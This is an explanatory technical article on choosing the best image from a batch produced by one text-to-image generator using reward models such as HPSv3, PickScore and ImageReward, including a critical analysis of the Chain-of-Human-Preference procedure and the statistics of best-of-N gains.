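# Choosing the best image from a batch: reward-model selection within one text-to-image generator

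## Why one prompt gives many images, and how a reward model scores them

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Each run starts from random noise, and different noise leads to a different image. A person who asks ten times for a dog on a skateboard therefore gets ten different pictures, of which a few may be excellent and one may show a dog with five legs. Best-of-N selection uses this variation by generating N images for the same prompt, scoring each with a second model that predicts human preference, and keeping the image with the highest score. The text-to-image model (from here on, the generator) stays unchanged.

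The method can only work if the images for one prompt really do differ in quality, and if the score tracks the difference.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. They typically work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Training takes the latent z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random noise ε. In a flow model the mixture is

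z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ ε

where τ runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. Diffusion models mix the two in other proportions, on the same principle. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the image's caption, and learns to predict the direction that separates the noise from the image. Generation starts at τ = 1 with noise alone, takes a small step along the predicted direction towards a clean image, and repeats until τ reaches 0. The prompt feeds into every step, and a setting known as classifier-free guidance controls how hard each step pushes towards it.

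This procedure requires no randomness after the start. In the experiments of *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) with Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two families of flow models, the starting noise was the only random input. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, this noise was a block of 16,384 numbers (16 × 32 × 32). Users set a seed, a single integer from which the software computes the block. Changing the seed from 41 to 42 replaces every number in it.

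Some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise between steps, and the seed controls that noise too. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested whether the starting noise or the noise added later matters by switching seeds partway through a 40-step run. The switch made no visible difference to the image. However, the test used DDIM, a sampler that by default adds no noise between steps, so it may have been unlikely to detect any effect of the later noise.

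The same prompt and seed do not always produce the same image. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares images generated from the same prompt and seed, once alone and once inside a batch. Exact reruns matched to the last bit, but moving a request into a batch usually changed the picture, probably because graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the batch, which changes the rounding errors. The change was slight for one diffusion model, but for another, running at 8-bit precision, structural similarity to the original fell to 0.68, where 1 means identical. In best-of-N selection, it is therefore safer to save the winning image itself than only its seed, which may not reproduce it.

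### Good seeds, bad seeds and the price of trying many

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also reports the largest test of how much seeds differ. It ran 1,024 seeds through more than 22,000 prompts on each of two generators, producing about 46 million images. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it compared each seed's images for 10,000 prompts with real photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the statistical distance between two sets of images (lower is better). The best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the seeds ranked in largely the same order on a second set of prompts. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images whatever the prompt.

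Those are tendencies of a seed across all prompts. Best-of-N only requires that some starting noises do better than others for the given prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises yield faithful images even under weak guidance, while others drift from the prompt under strong guidance. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that the starting noise also affects whether an image has the right number of objects in the right places.

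Better generators still produce worse images from some seeds than from others, but the flaws are harder to see, according to *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026). With Stable Diffusion 3.0 or Hunyuan DiT, a bad seed gives an image that looks convincing at first glance but has a malformed object, a wrong layout or a colour on the wrong object. Selection is therefore still useful, but it now depends on catching these subtler flaws.

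Generating more images also costs more money, because each step from noise to image is a pass through a large network (with guidance, often two passes). The current diffusion and flow models that Conde and colleagues tested ran for 30 to 50 steps per image. At 50 steps per image, a batch of 16 takes 800 steps. Running the images in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Distilled generators such as SDXL Turbo, which need only one step, lower the price of each image, but a batch of N still costs N times as much as one image.

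It is hard to save computation by dropping bad candidates early, because a half-finished image is a poor guide to the finished one. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored the generator's running estimate of the final image throughout a 40-step run, for one prompt and several seeds. All the scores were low up to step 15. Better candidates began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good images from bad only after step 30. A person who relies on the score alone must therefore run about three quarters of the steps for every image. To try to avoid this, Zhang and colleagues rank seeds by how much of the generator's internal attention falls on the prompt's main nouns in the first few steps, and finish only the top-ranked ones.

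### Learning a score from pairs of images

A reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, r, that is meant to be higher when people would like the image more. Most people can say which of two images they prefer, but few can give a single image a score such as 7.3, so the training data consist of pairs of images for the same prompt, with the preferred one marked.

The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers image a to image b at

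P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the reward model scores image a at 1.2 and image b at 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose a over b 73 per cent of the time. The training loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose a, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose b. Training adjusts the network to reduce these losses across the whole dataset, which raises the score of each chosen image and lowers that of its rival, with the strongest push where the prediction was most wrong.

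The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.73. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models do not share a scale. Because both images in a training pair answer the same prompt, training does not determine how scores for different prompts compare either. These limits do not affect best-of-N, which only needs to rank images made from the same prompt. The size of the gap still indicates how likely the higher-scoring image is to be preferred. A lead of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.525, which is barely better than chance.

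### The reward models in use

The best-known reward models for images date from 2023 and build on networks already trained to match images with text. The most common of these networks is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption belongs to which image.

*Human Preference Score* (2023), or HPS, fine-tuned CLIP on choices from a Discord channel for users of image generators. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), its score is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, was built on a similar network called BLIP and trained on 136,892 pairs, which trained annotators produced by ranking four to nine images per prompt. PickScore, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million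 choices by users of a public web app, who typed their own prompts and clicked on the better of two images. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), or HPSv2, also used CLIP, but with a much larger dataset of about 798,000 choices by contract workers.

"Human preference" means different things across these models because each is trained on image pairs judged by different people under different instructions. Kirstain and colleagues argue that paid annotators lack the original intent of the person who wrote the prompt, and so cannot fully judge which image fits that intent. App users and Discord users have that intent, but the survey notes that the Discord data lean strongly towards certain styles.

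Newer reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images and can answer questions about them. HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) puts a small scoring network on top of the VLM Qwen2-VL and trains both. The accompanying dataset has 1.17 million comparisons, and for most of its sources, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. Because annotators disagree, HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. To predict which of two images people will prefer, it averages the sigmoid over both images' possible scores.

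A VLM can also serve as a reward model without preference training. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the VLM whether an image is a good image of the prompt and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the reward model from a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It mixes a small amount of noise into a finished latent, using the formula above with τ = 0.005, because the network was trained only on noisy input. It then computes a score from the activity of the network's middle and late layers. When the image comes from the same family of models, the latent can be scored without decoding it into pixels, and scoring is 1.65 times as fast as with HPSv3.

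### Best-of-N, the picker and the judge

With a reward model in hand the selection rule is short. For a prompt c and images x₁ to x_N from one generator, best-of-N keeps

x* = the xᵢ with the highest r(xᵢ, c).

N is the batch size. The picker is whatever chooses the image, and may be a reward model, a VLM or a person. Many papers call it a "verifier". The judge is whatever evaluates the chosen image afterwards.

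If the same reward model both picks the image and judges the result, the test proves very little. The highest of sixteen scores can never be lower than the first, whatever the scores measure, so even a picker that assigned random scores would show a large improvement by its own scores. A fair test needs a separate judge, preferably people. A second reward model is a weaker substitute because these models share training data and may well share mistakes. According to Yang and colleagues, for example, HPSv3's training data includes samples from the datasets behind both PickScore and ImageReward. A separate judge matters even more with large batches, where the picker's score can keep rising while the images get worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation.

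### History: from CLIP reranking to learned preferences

Selecting the best image from a batch predates the diffusion models that now dominate. The first DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in 2021, built an image as a sequence of 1,024 tokens and drew each at random from predicted probabilities, so its repeated runs also gave different images. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) generated 512 images per caption and reranked them with CLIP, crediting similar work by Razavi and colleagues from 2019. Unless otherwise noted, all samples and measurements in the paper come from after the reranking. OpenAI's *DALL·E* announcement used the same method and showed the top 32 of 512 images for each caption, so the results that impressed people in 2021 came from the generator and the reranker together.

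The practice spread quickly. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on Google's Parti, reranked images with a different image-text model, CoCa, and reported that this took little compute for a small batch. *LogicRank* (2022) addressed prompts with exact requirements, such as one red cube with one blue sphere to its right, and proposed replacing CLIP with a logical reasoning system to find the correct image among hundreds.

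CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, but a picture can match its caption and still be ugly. The preference models of 2023 were built to predict what people like, and their developers tested them from the start by having people judge the images the models selected. Xu and colleagues took prompts with 9, 25 or 64 existing images and had annotators rank the selections of several scorers. ImageReward's selections beat CLIP's in 69.3 per cent of comparisons on average. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, and annotators preferred PickScore's choice to a single ordinary image 71.4 per cent of the time. Each batch combined only five starting noises with twenty rewordings of the prompt (using words such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning"), so the result does not isolate the effect of choosing a seed.

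By 2025, Ma and colleagues were calling this step "sample-wise preference" to distinguish it from choosing between generators. They run it over several rounds.

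## The selection rule, in one batch and in repeated rounds

Repeated rounds of best-of-N amount to one large batch if every round starts afresh. In HPSv3's procedure, each round instead starts from the winner of the last, so selection becomes a search and the images it produces depend on one another.

### The rule for one batch

Written out with the generator G and N different seeds s₁ to s_N, best-of-N for a prompt c returns

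x* = G(c, sⱼ), where j = argmaxᵢ r(G(c, sᵢ), c)

"Argmax" is the index at which a quantity is largest. If four images score 10.9, 11.6, 9.8 and 11.2, then j = 2 and the user receives the second image. Ma and colleagues' published usage example takes only HPSv3's mean as the score and ignores the spread, so an image with a slightly higher mean is chosen even if its score is less certain.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or replacing each with its exponential, doesn't change which image wins. It also returns an image even when none in the batch is good enough. For example, if every dog in the batch has five legs, the user still gets one of those images. A minimum score could reject such a batch, but the threshold would be hard to set because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

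The result is best-of-16 whether a program generates sixteen images at once, generates them one by one and stores only the best so far, or splits them into four batches of four and picks the best of the four winners. Repeated rounds differ from one large batch only if they use the results of earlier rounds.

### Other uses of the same score

Reward models also help people choose between generators, which Ma and colleagues call "model-wise preference". The natural way to compare generators is to average their scores over several images. The data behind HPSv3 cover both model-wise and sample-wise preference. For their new annotations, Ma and colleagues mostly paired images from different generators, but they also trained on 150,000 choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, made between its images. They describe these choices as crucial for their repeated selection procedure.

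Steering acts before the image is finished. A program can drop weak candidates early or calculate which change to the noise would raise the score. *ReNO* does the second with one-step generators, using reward models to optimise the starting noise. In its online demo, a run takes about 25 to 60 seconds, and users can give more weight to ImageReward for closer prompt following or to HPS and PickScore for looks. Best-of-N never alters the noise, so the user could have got any image it returns from a single run by chance.

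Training on the reward changes the generator's weights. Ma and colleagues also did this by running a reinforcement learning method called DanceGRPO for 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method generates several images, compares each image's score with the average, and adjusts the weights to make above-average images more likely. Selection doesn't change the weights, so each new prompt needs a new batch.

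### Chain-of-Human-Preference, step by step

Ma and colleagues' procedure, Chain-of-Human-Preference (CoHP), first chooses a generator and then selects repeatedly among its images. The name alludes to chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, but CoHP involves only generating, scoring and choosing, with no written reasoning.

**The model-wise stage.** Four generators compete: Flux-dev, Kolors, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each makes four images for the prompt, and HPSv3 scores them. For generator m with scores r_m1 to r_m4, CoHP computes

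r̄_m = (r_m1 + r_m2 + r_m3 + r_m4) / 4

and keeps the generator with the highest average, m* = argmax_m r̄_m.

The generator with the higher average score can be different from the one that made the best image. Suppose generator A scores 10 four times, while B scores 6, 8, 11 and 13. A has the higher average, 10 against 9.5, but B made the two best images. B may well be the better choice for someone who plans to generate many images and keep only one. Comparing averages also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Replacing each score with its exponential would preserve the order but give B the higher average.

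Four images are a small sample for this decision. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark of 12,000 prompts, Kolors averages 10.55, Flux-dev 10.43 and Playground 10.27, with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium far behind at 5.31. Images from a single generator differ by much more than the gap between the top three. *HPSv3++*, a later paper that extends the reward model, reports that HPSv3 scores within groups of images had a standard deviation of 2.79 for the generator Qwen-Image and 1.07 early in a reinforcement learning run. Even at 1.07, chance would typically shift an average of four images by about 0.5. Generators may differ more on a particular prompt than they do overall, but when the leaders are close, chance will often determine which one scores higher.

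**The sample-wise stage.** The chosen generator now makes N images in each of S rounds. Write x_nk for image n of round k, and r_nk for its score. Each round has a winner,

y_k = the image with the highest r_nk in round k,

which becomes the reference image for the next round. CoHP blends it with fresh noise, and the generator turns the mixture back into N new images, guided by the original prompt. After the last round, CoHP returns

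x* = the image with the highest r_nk in all S rounds.

A setting called denoising strength controls how much of the reference survives. The documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running AI models, specifies that a strength of 1.0 replaces the initial image entirely with noise. In a flow model with evenly spaced steps, a strength of 0.8 means starting from roughly

z = 0.2 z_ref + 0.8 ε

where z_ref is the reference image's latent and ε is the new noise. At 0.5, the two have equal weight. Ma and colleagues use 0.8 for the first two rounds and 0.5 for the other two, so early rounds can change a picture substantially while later ones mostly rework its details. The first round also starts from an existing image. According to Ma and colleagues' project page, CoHP selects the best image from the initial generation and then refines it.

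Suppose the winners of four rounds score 11.6, 12.7, 12.4 and 12.5. Round 4 starts from the image that scored 12.4, because CoHP passes on the winner of the latest round, not the best image so far. The user receives the 12.7 image from round 2, so the last two rounds used compute without improving the result. The final formula covers only the sample-wise rounds, so an image from the model-wise stage cannot be chosen, even if it outscores every later image.

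The model-wise stage makes 4 × 4 = 16 images. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the batch size for the sample-wise stage, but Ma and colleagues' diagram shows four scored images in each round. At that size, four rounds would add another 16 images, for a total of 32.

The second 16 images take less compute because image-to-image software usually skips the part of the run that the reference image replaces. A strength of 0.8, for example, takes about 80 per cent of the usual steps. The sample-wise stage therefore takes about as much compute as generating 4 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 10.4 images from scratch.

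### Why later rounds are not independent draws

At a strength of 1.0, every round would start from pure noise, with nothing kept from the reference image, so four rounds of four would be ordinary best-of-16. Below 1.0, each image in a round starts partly from the previous winner and partly from its own noise. The images differ, but they are variations on one picture rather than samples from the full range the generator could produce for the prompt. Because they are not independent draws, the formulas for independent draws do not apply, and 16 images from a chain are not equivalent to a batch of 16.

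The dependence between rounds can help. If one image in ten has a good composition, one in ten has well-drawn hands, and the two are unrelated, only one independent draw in a hundred will have both. A chain can find a good composition first and keep it while later rounds redraw the hands.

Starting each round from the best image of the previous one can also hurt. Suppose the prompt asks for three cups, and the generator gets the number right in 30 per cent of independent draws. The chance that all 16 images in an ordinary batch have the wrong number is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. The chance that the first four images in a chain all have the wrong number is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, and the next round then has to start from one of these faulty pictures. A later round may still correct the error at a strength of 0.8, but this is less likely at 0.5, when half of the mixture comes from the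 faulty picture.

Mistakes by the picker persist in the same way. In a single batch, an overrated image does harm only if it gets the highest score. In a chain, it does harm if it wins any round before the last, because the next round starts from it. This fits the supplement, where Ma and colleagues credit the model-wise stage with sound composition and the sample-wise stage with finer detail. If the composition is wrong at the start, the refinement is much less able to repair it.

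### What the ablation measures

To decide how many rounds to run, Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from their benchmark and computed HPSv3 scores for one to five rounds of each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-wise | 11.34 | 11.46 | 11.68 | 11.69 | 11.65 |
| Sample-wise | 11.59 | 12.69 | 12.64 | 12.84 | 12.82 |

They write that the sample-wise score "consistently improves from Round 1 to Round 4", but it dips in round 3. The score gains 1.25 points by round 4, of which round 2 adds 1.10 and rounds 3 and 4 together add 0.15. On these figures, stopping after two rounds would have kept most of the gain and needed only half as many images in this stage.

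It is unclear what the figures average. CoHP returns the best image of all rounds, so adding a round to the same run can never lower the best score so far, yet the sample-wise row falls twice, by 0.05 and 0.02. The figures must therefore be either separate scores for each round or results from separate runs with new noise. With 1,000 prompts, new noise could easily shift an average by several hundredths of a point, so both dips may be chance.

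The model-wise row has a similar problem. It probably shows the score of a selected or newly generated image, because it rises by 0.35 as the number of images grows. It cannot be the winning generator's average score, which should fall. With one image per generator, the winner has often just been lucky, and averaging over more images removes some of the luck.

HPSv3 both selects the images and scores the results in this test, so how strongly the gain counts as evidence depends on what the figures represent. If they are the best scores so far from separate runs, they would rise with more rounds even if the scores were random. But with independent draws and normally distributed scores, the third round should add about half as much as the second, and in the table it adds nothing.

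The pattern looks more like the best score within each round. In that case, random scores would give a flat row, since the best of four random numbers is on average no higher in round 4 than in round 1. The jump in round 2 then means that images made from a high-scoring reference tend to score highly too. The blending passes on whatever HPSv3 rewards, which may be better anatomy and sharper detail but could equally be a superficial feature that the model overrates. Ma and colleagues observed excessive colour saturation when they used PickScore instead of HPSv3.

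The ablation has no plain best-of-N baseline, so it cannot show that refinement beats a larger batch. A rough estimate suggests that the two could be close even by HPSv3's own score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 independent images scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With Kolors' benchmark average of 10.55 as the mean, that is about 12.4 if the standard deviation is 1.07 and about 15.5 if it is 2.79. CoHP's 12.84 is near the bottom of this range. The estimate is inconclusive because the standard deviations come from other generators and the prompts differ, but it does not support assuming that CoHP is better.

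### What the user study compares

Ma and colleagues ran the whole CoHP procedure with each of four reward models: HPSv3, HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. In a study based on 100 text-image pairs, people compared the images from the HPSv3 version with those from each of the others. They preferred the HPSv3 version in 87 per cent of comparisons with the ImageReward version, and Ma and colleagues report a clear advantage over the other two. If the 87 per cent comes from one verdict on each of 100 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 79 to 92 per cent, so the preference is unlikely to be chance.

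The result favours HPSv3 as the reward model for CoHP. But every image in the study had gone through CoHP, so the result can't show whether CoHP improves on a single ordinary image. An 87 per cent win rate could mean that HPSv3 makes images much better or that ImageReward makes them worse.

Nor does the study isolate the choice among images from one generator, because each reward model also chose the generator. Ma and colleagues show four example prompts, labelled with the generator chosen in each case:

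| Example | HPSv3 | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church tower and mountains | Kolors | Playground | Playground | Playground |
| Olympus camera | Flux | Playground | Playground | Playground |
| Cats in a quantum tube | Kolors | Playground | Flux | Playground |
| A neon girl | Flux | Playground | Kolors | Playground |

HPSv3 never chose the same generator as any of the other reward models. If the 100 pairs in the study followed a similar pattern, people were often comparing an image from Kolors or Flux with one from Playground, and their preferences may have depended more on the generator than on how well the reward model picked among its images.

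Ma and colleagues did not test plain best-of-N at equal compute, with either HPSv3 or people as the judge. A direct test would run both methods on the same prompts with the same generator. Best-of-N would select from ten images made from scratch, while the chain would run four rounds of four images at strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. Both would use almost the same compute, apart from a few extra scorings and the chain's first reference image. People would then choose between the two winners, and comparing each winner with an ordinary single image from the same generator would show how much each method had gained.

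## How much a batch of N images can be expected to gain

In a plain batch, each image comes from its own seed, independently of the others. The expected gain can then be calculated from the batch size, how much the images for a prompt differ in quality, and how closely the score follows true quality.

### The expected score of the winner

Suppose the scores of a generator's images for one prompt follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure each score in standard deviations above the prompt's average. The winning score lies below some value x only if all N scores do. One score lies below x with probability Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so all N do with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the winning score, and its average is

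m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself. For most N the integral has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate it easily:

| Batch size N | Expected maximum m_N | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 |

The second image adds 0.56 standard deviations. Going from 32 images to 64 adds 0.27, for 32 times the extra cost.

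The last column shows a popular approximation, using natural logarithms as throughout. It grows at the right rate for very large N but is much too high for any realistic batch. At N = 10,000 it gives 4.29, when the true value is 3.85. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend dropping it unless N is "fantastically large". For a quick estimate, Chen and Tyler (1999) use the normal quantile at 0.5264^(1/N), which gives 2.33 for N = 64.

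Real scores may not be normally distributed. If most images for a prompt already score close to the reward model's maximum, for example, the gain levels off sooner. For any distribution without ties, the best of N images outscores one further image with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest score. This probability is 80 per cent for N = 4 and 94 per cent for N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit and that ties can only lower the probability. These wins are measured by the reward model's own scores, and people may disagree with them.

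### From a higher score to a better image

To get from score to true quality, measure both in standard deviations among the images for one prompt, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. True quality q then splits into a part that the score s predicts and a part that it misses:

q = ρ s + √(1 − ρ²) e

where e has mean zero and is independent of s. Choosing the highest score raises s to m_N on average. It does nothing to e, which still averages zero. The expected gain in true quality is therefore

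ρ × m_N

standard deviations.

With ρ = 0.5, a batch of 16 gains 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations of true quality. A perfect picker, with ρ = 1, would gain almost as much (0.85) from three images. At N = 64, the gain with ρ = 0.5 is 1.17, about what a perfect picker would gain from five images. Under the same assumptions, the winner of a batch of 16 scores higher than a single image generated separately 94 per cent of the time, and is truly better about 74 per cent of the time.

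Improving the picker can raise the gain more than enlarging the batch. At N = 16, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain to 1.06. With ρ still at 0.5, reaching that gain would take a batch of about 36 images.

The winner's lead in score also overstates its lead in quality, because images win partly by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes this with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will share. In the simplest case, the score is true quality plus independent noise, on the same scale. True quality then accounts for ρ² of the score's variance, and the expected true lead is ρ² times the measured lead. With ρ = 0.5, a winner that scores 2 points above the generator's average for the prompt is on average only half a point better in true quality.

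Hu and Tang's evidence comes from language models that rewrote their own instructions. The models proposed four versions at a time, and Hu and Tang compared the best version's lead on a small test with its lead on separate questions. With a 16-question test, 1 to 51 per cent of the lead remained on the separate questions, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the normal model predicted the remaining share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. It overestimated that share where the true effects had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution.

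If ρ is positive, the formula predicts that true quality keeps rising with N, but more and more slowly. This prediction assumes normality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that heavy-tailed scoring errors can eventually cancel the gain.

### Images that are either right or wrong

Some prompts have a definite requirement, such as three cups on a table, and an image either meets it or fails. Let p be the share of the generator's images for a prompt that are correct. All N images in a batch are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so a perfect picker succeeds with probability

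1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives this for an easy, a hard and a very hard prompt, and for the average of the three:

| Share correct, p | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 87% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 18.5% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% |
| Average of the three | 15% | 35% | 53% | 69% |

For a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct image, the easy prompt needs 6 images, the hard one 59 and the very hard one 1,497. Someone who stops at the first correct image needs 1/p images on average, which is 2.5, 20 and 500 for the three prompts.

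The bottom row rises much more slowly than the success rate of a prompt of average difficulty. If all three prompts had p = 0.151, their average, a perfect picker would succeed 93 per cent of the time at N = 16, but with the actual mixture it succeeds 53 per cent of the time. By then the easy prompt almost always succeeds, so more images for it add little, while the success rate on the very hard prompt has barely risen. Averaging over prompts of different difficulty always flattens the curve in this way, because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises by less and less as p increases.

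In practice, differences in difficulty between prompts greatly reduce the gain from a batch. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts that asked for particular objects, counts, colours or positions. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. Single images were correct 41.2 per cent of the time. If every prompt had been equally hard, a perfect picker with 16 images would have succeeded on 99.98 per cent of them, but the measured figure was 75.6 per cent. Difficulty also varied widely among the 156 prompts that Bhatnagar classed as hard, where single images were correct 5.4 per cent of the time. If those prompts had been equally hard, a perfect picker with 128 images would have succeeded on 99.9 per cent of them, but the measured figure was 76.9 per cent.

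A generator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much selection can add. Two generators with the same average can have very different curves, depending on how their successes are spread over the prompts.

### Only the variation within one prompt counts

Two generators that are each correct half the time can gain very different amounts from a batch. In this example, the first has a 50 per cent chance of getting each image right, whatever the prompt, while the second always gets half of the prompts right and always gets the rest wrong. With 16 images per prompt and a perfect picker, the first succeeds on 99.998 per cent of prompts and the second stays at 50 per cent. The second generator's images vary just as much overall, but all of the variation is between prompts, and the picker can only choose among images made from the same prompt.

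The correlation ρ needs the same care, because only the correlation among images for the same prompt matters. A reward model may have learned that portraits tend to come out better than crowd scenes, which raises its correlation with quality over a mixed set of prompts but doesn't help it choose among sixteen crowd scenes. The gain also depends on how much the images for a prompt differ in quality. In the units of a quality scale, it is ρ × σ × m_N, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality within the prompt. If every seed gives almost the same picture, σ is close to zero and so is the gain.

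Further training can make a generator's images more alike. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. By a measure of visual variety, 32 images for one prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different ones for the original and 3.1 for the trained version. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) measured how such a change can affect selection. They tested the same kind of pair on GenEval2, a benchmark of 800 prompts that combine several requirements, and selected images by the benchmark's own score. The original generator's score rose from 0.18 with one image to 0.69 with the best of 128, while the trained version's rose from 0.24 to 0.67. They found that training had improved typical images but made the rare best ones, which large batches depend on, slightly worse.

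Stronger guidance may involve a similar trade-off. On 87 trial prompts, Bhatnagar found that single images were correct 45.3 per cent of the time at a guidance of 7 and 39.6 per cent at 2.5. With 32 images and a perfect picker, the lower setting did better, at 78.2 per cent against 75.9, but the difference is only two prompts and could be chance. Variety also helps little if too few images are good. At a guidance of 1, single images were correct 22.1 per cent of the time, and the best of 32 reached only 59.8 per cent.

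If the generator never draws what the prompt asks for, p is zero, and so is 1 − (1 − p)^N for any N. Some prompts come close to this. Bhatnagar took 20 prompts that the reinforcement-learning version had solved but the original had missed in 128 attempts, and ran the original up to 1,024 attempts. The original solved ten of them, typically about once in several hundred images, which is near the 0.002 in the table. Bhatnagar found no correct image for the other ten. Eight of these asked for a position together with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

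No success in 1,024 attempts does not prove that p is zero. A true rate of 0.3 per cent would produce such a run about one time in twenty. People also checked only the images that the automatic judges had passed, so they could have missed a correct image that the judges rejected. The difference between zero and 0.3 per cent hardly matters to someone generating 16 images, since even at the higher rate about 95 batches in 100 would contain no correct image.

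### How far selection moves from the generator's own images

Selection changes how often each kind of image reaches the user. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made an image, averaged over the selected images. It is zero when selection changes nothing.

Let u be an image's score quantile, the share of the generator's images for the prompt that score below it. The image is selected if the other N − 1 images in the batch all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Since it could be any of the N images in the batch, selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be the output as in a single draw. At N = 16, an image at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 83rd percentile stays as likely as before, and one with the median score becomes 1/2,048 as likely.

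The divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)) over the winners, or log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). For the highest of N independent draws, log u averages −1/N. If no two images tie, this gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Once N is large, doubling the batch adds about 0.69.

The KL formula does not depend on how good the reward model is. A reward model that preferred blue pictures would shift the distribution just as far as a good one, without improving quality. KL therefore measures only how far the selected images' distribution is from the generator's, and ρ determines how much quality improves as a result.

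If scores are normally distributed, no reweighting of the generator's images can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, where KL is the divergence from the generator's original distribution. For best-of-N's KL at N = 16, this limit is 1.92, and best-of-N gains 1.77, or 92 per cent of it. Beirami and colleagues also find best-of-N close to optimal in their examples when they plot its win rate against KL.

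Beirami and colleagues' main result is a proof that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of N is good with probability 1 − 1/2^N. Selection can at most double the frequency of the good output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and grows without limit.

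The gap appears when the batch is likely to contain the same output several times. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. Their proof covers models with a finite number of outputs, such as language models, and they credit later work by Youssef Mroueh with extending the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models. Two seeds almost never produce identical pixels, so for images the formula should be nearly exact when the reward model gives finely graded scores. The formula can be far too high when the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, because many images will share the top score and the choice among them is random.

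### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

A single pool of n images per prompt is enough to estimate best-of-N performance for every N from 1 to n. The estimate for each N is the average best-of-N result over all subsets of N images from the pool.

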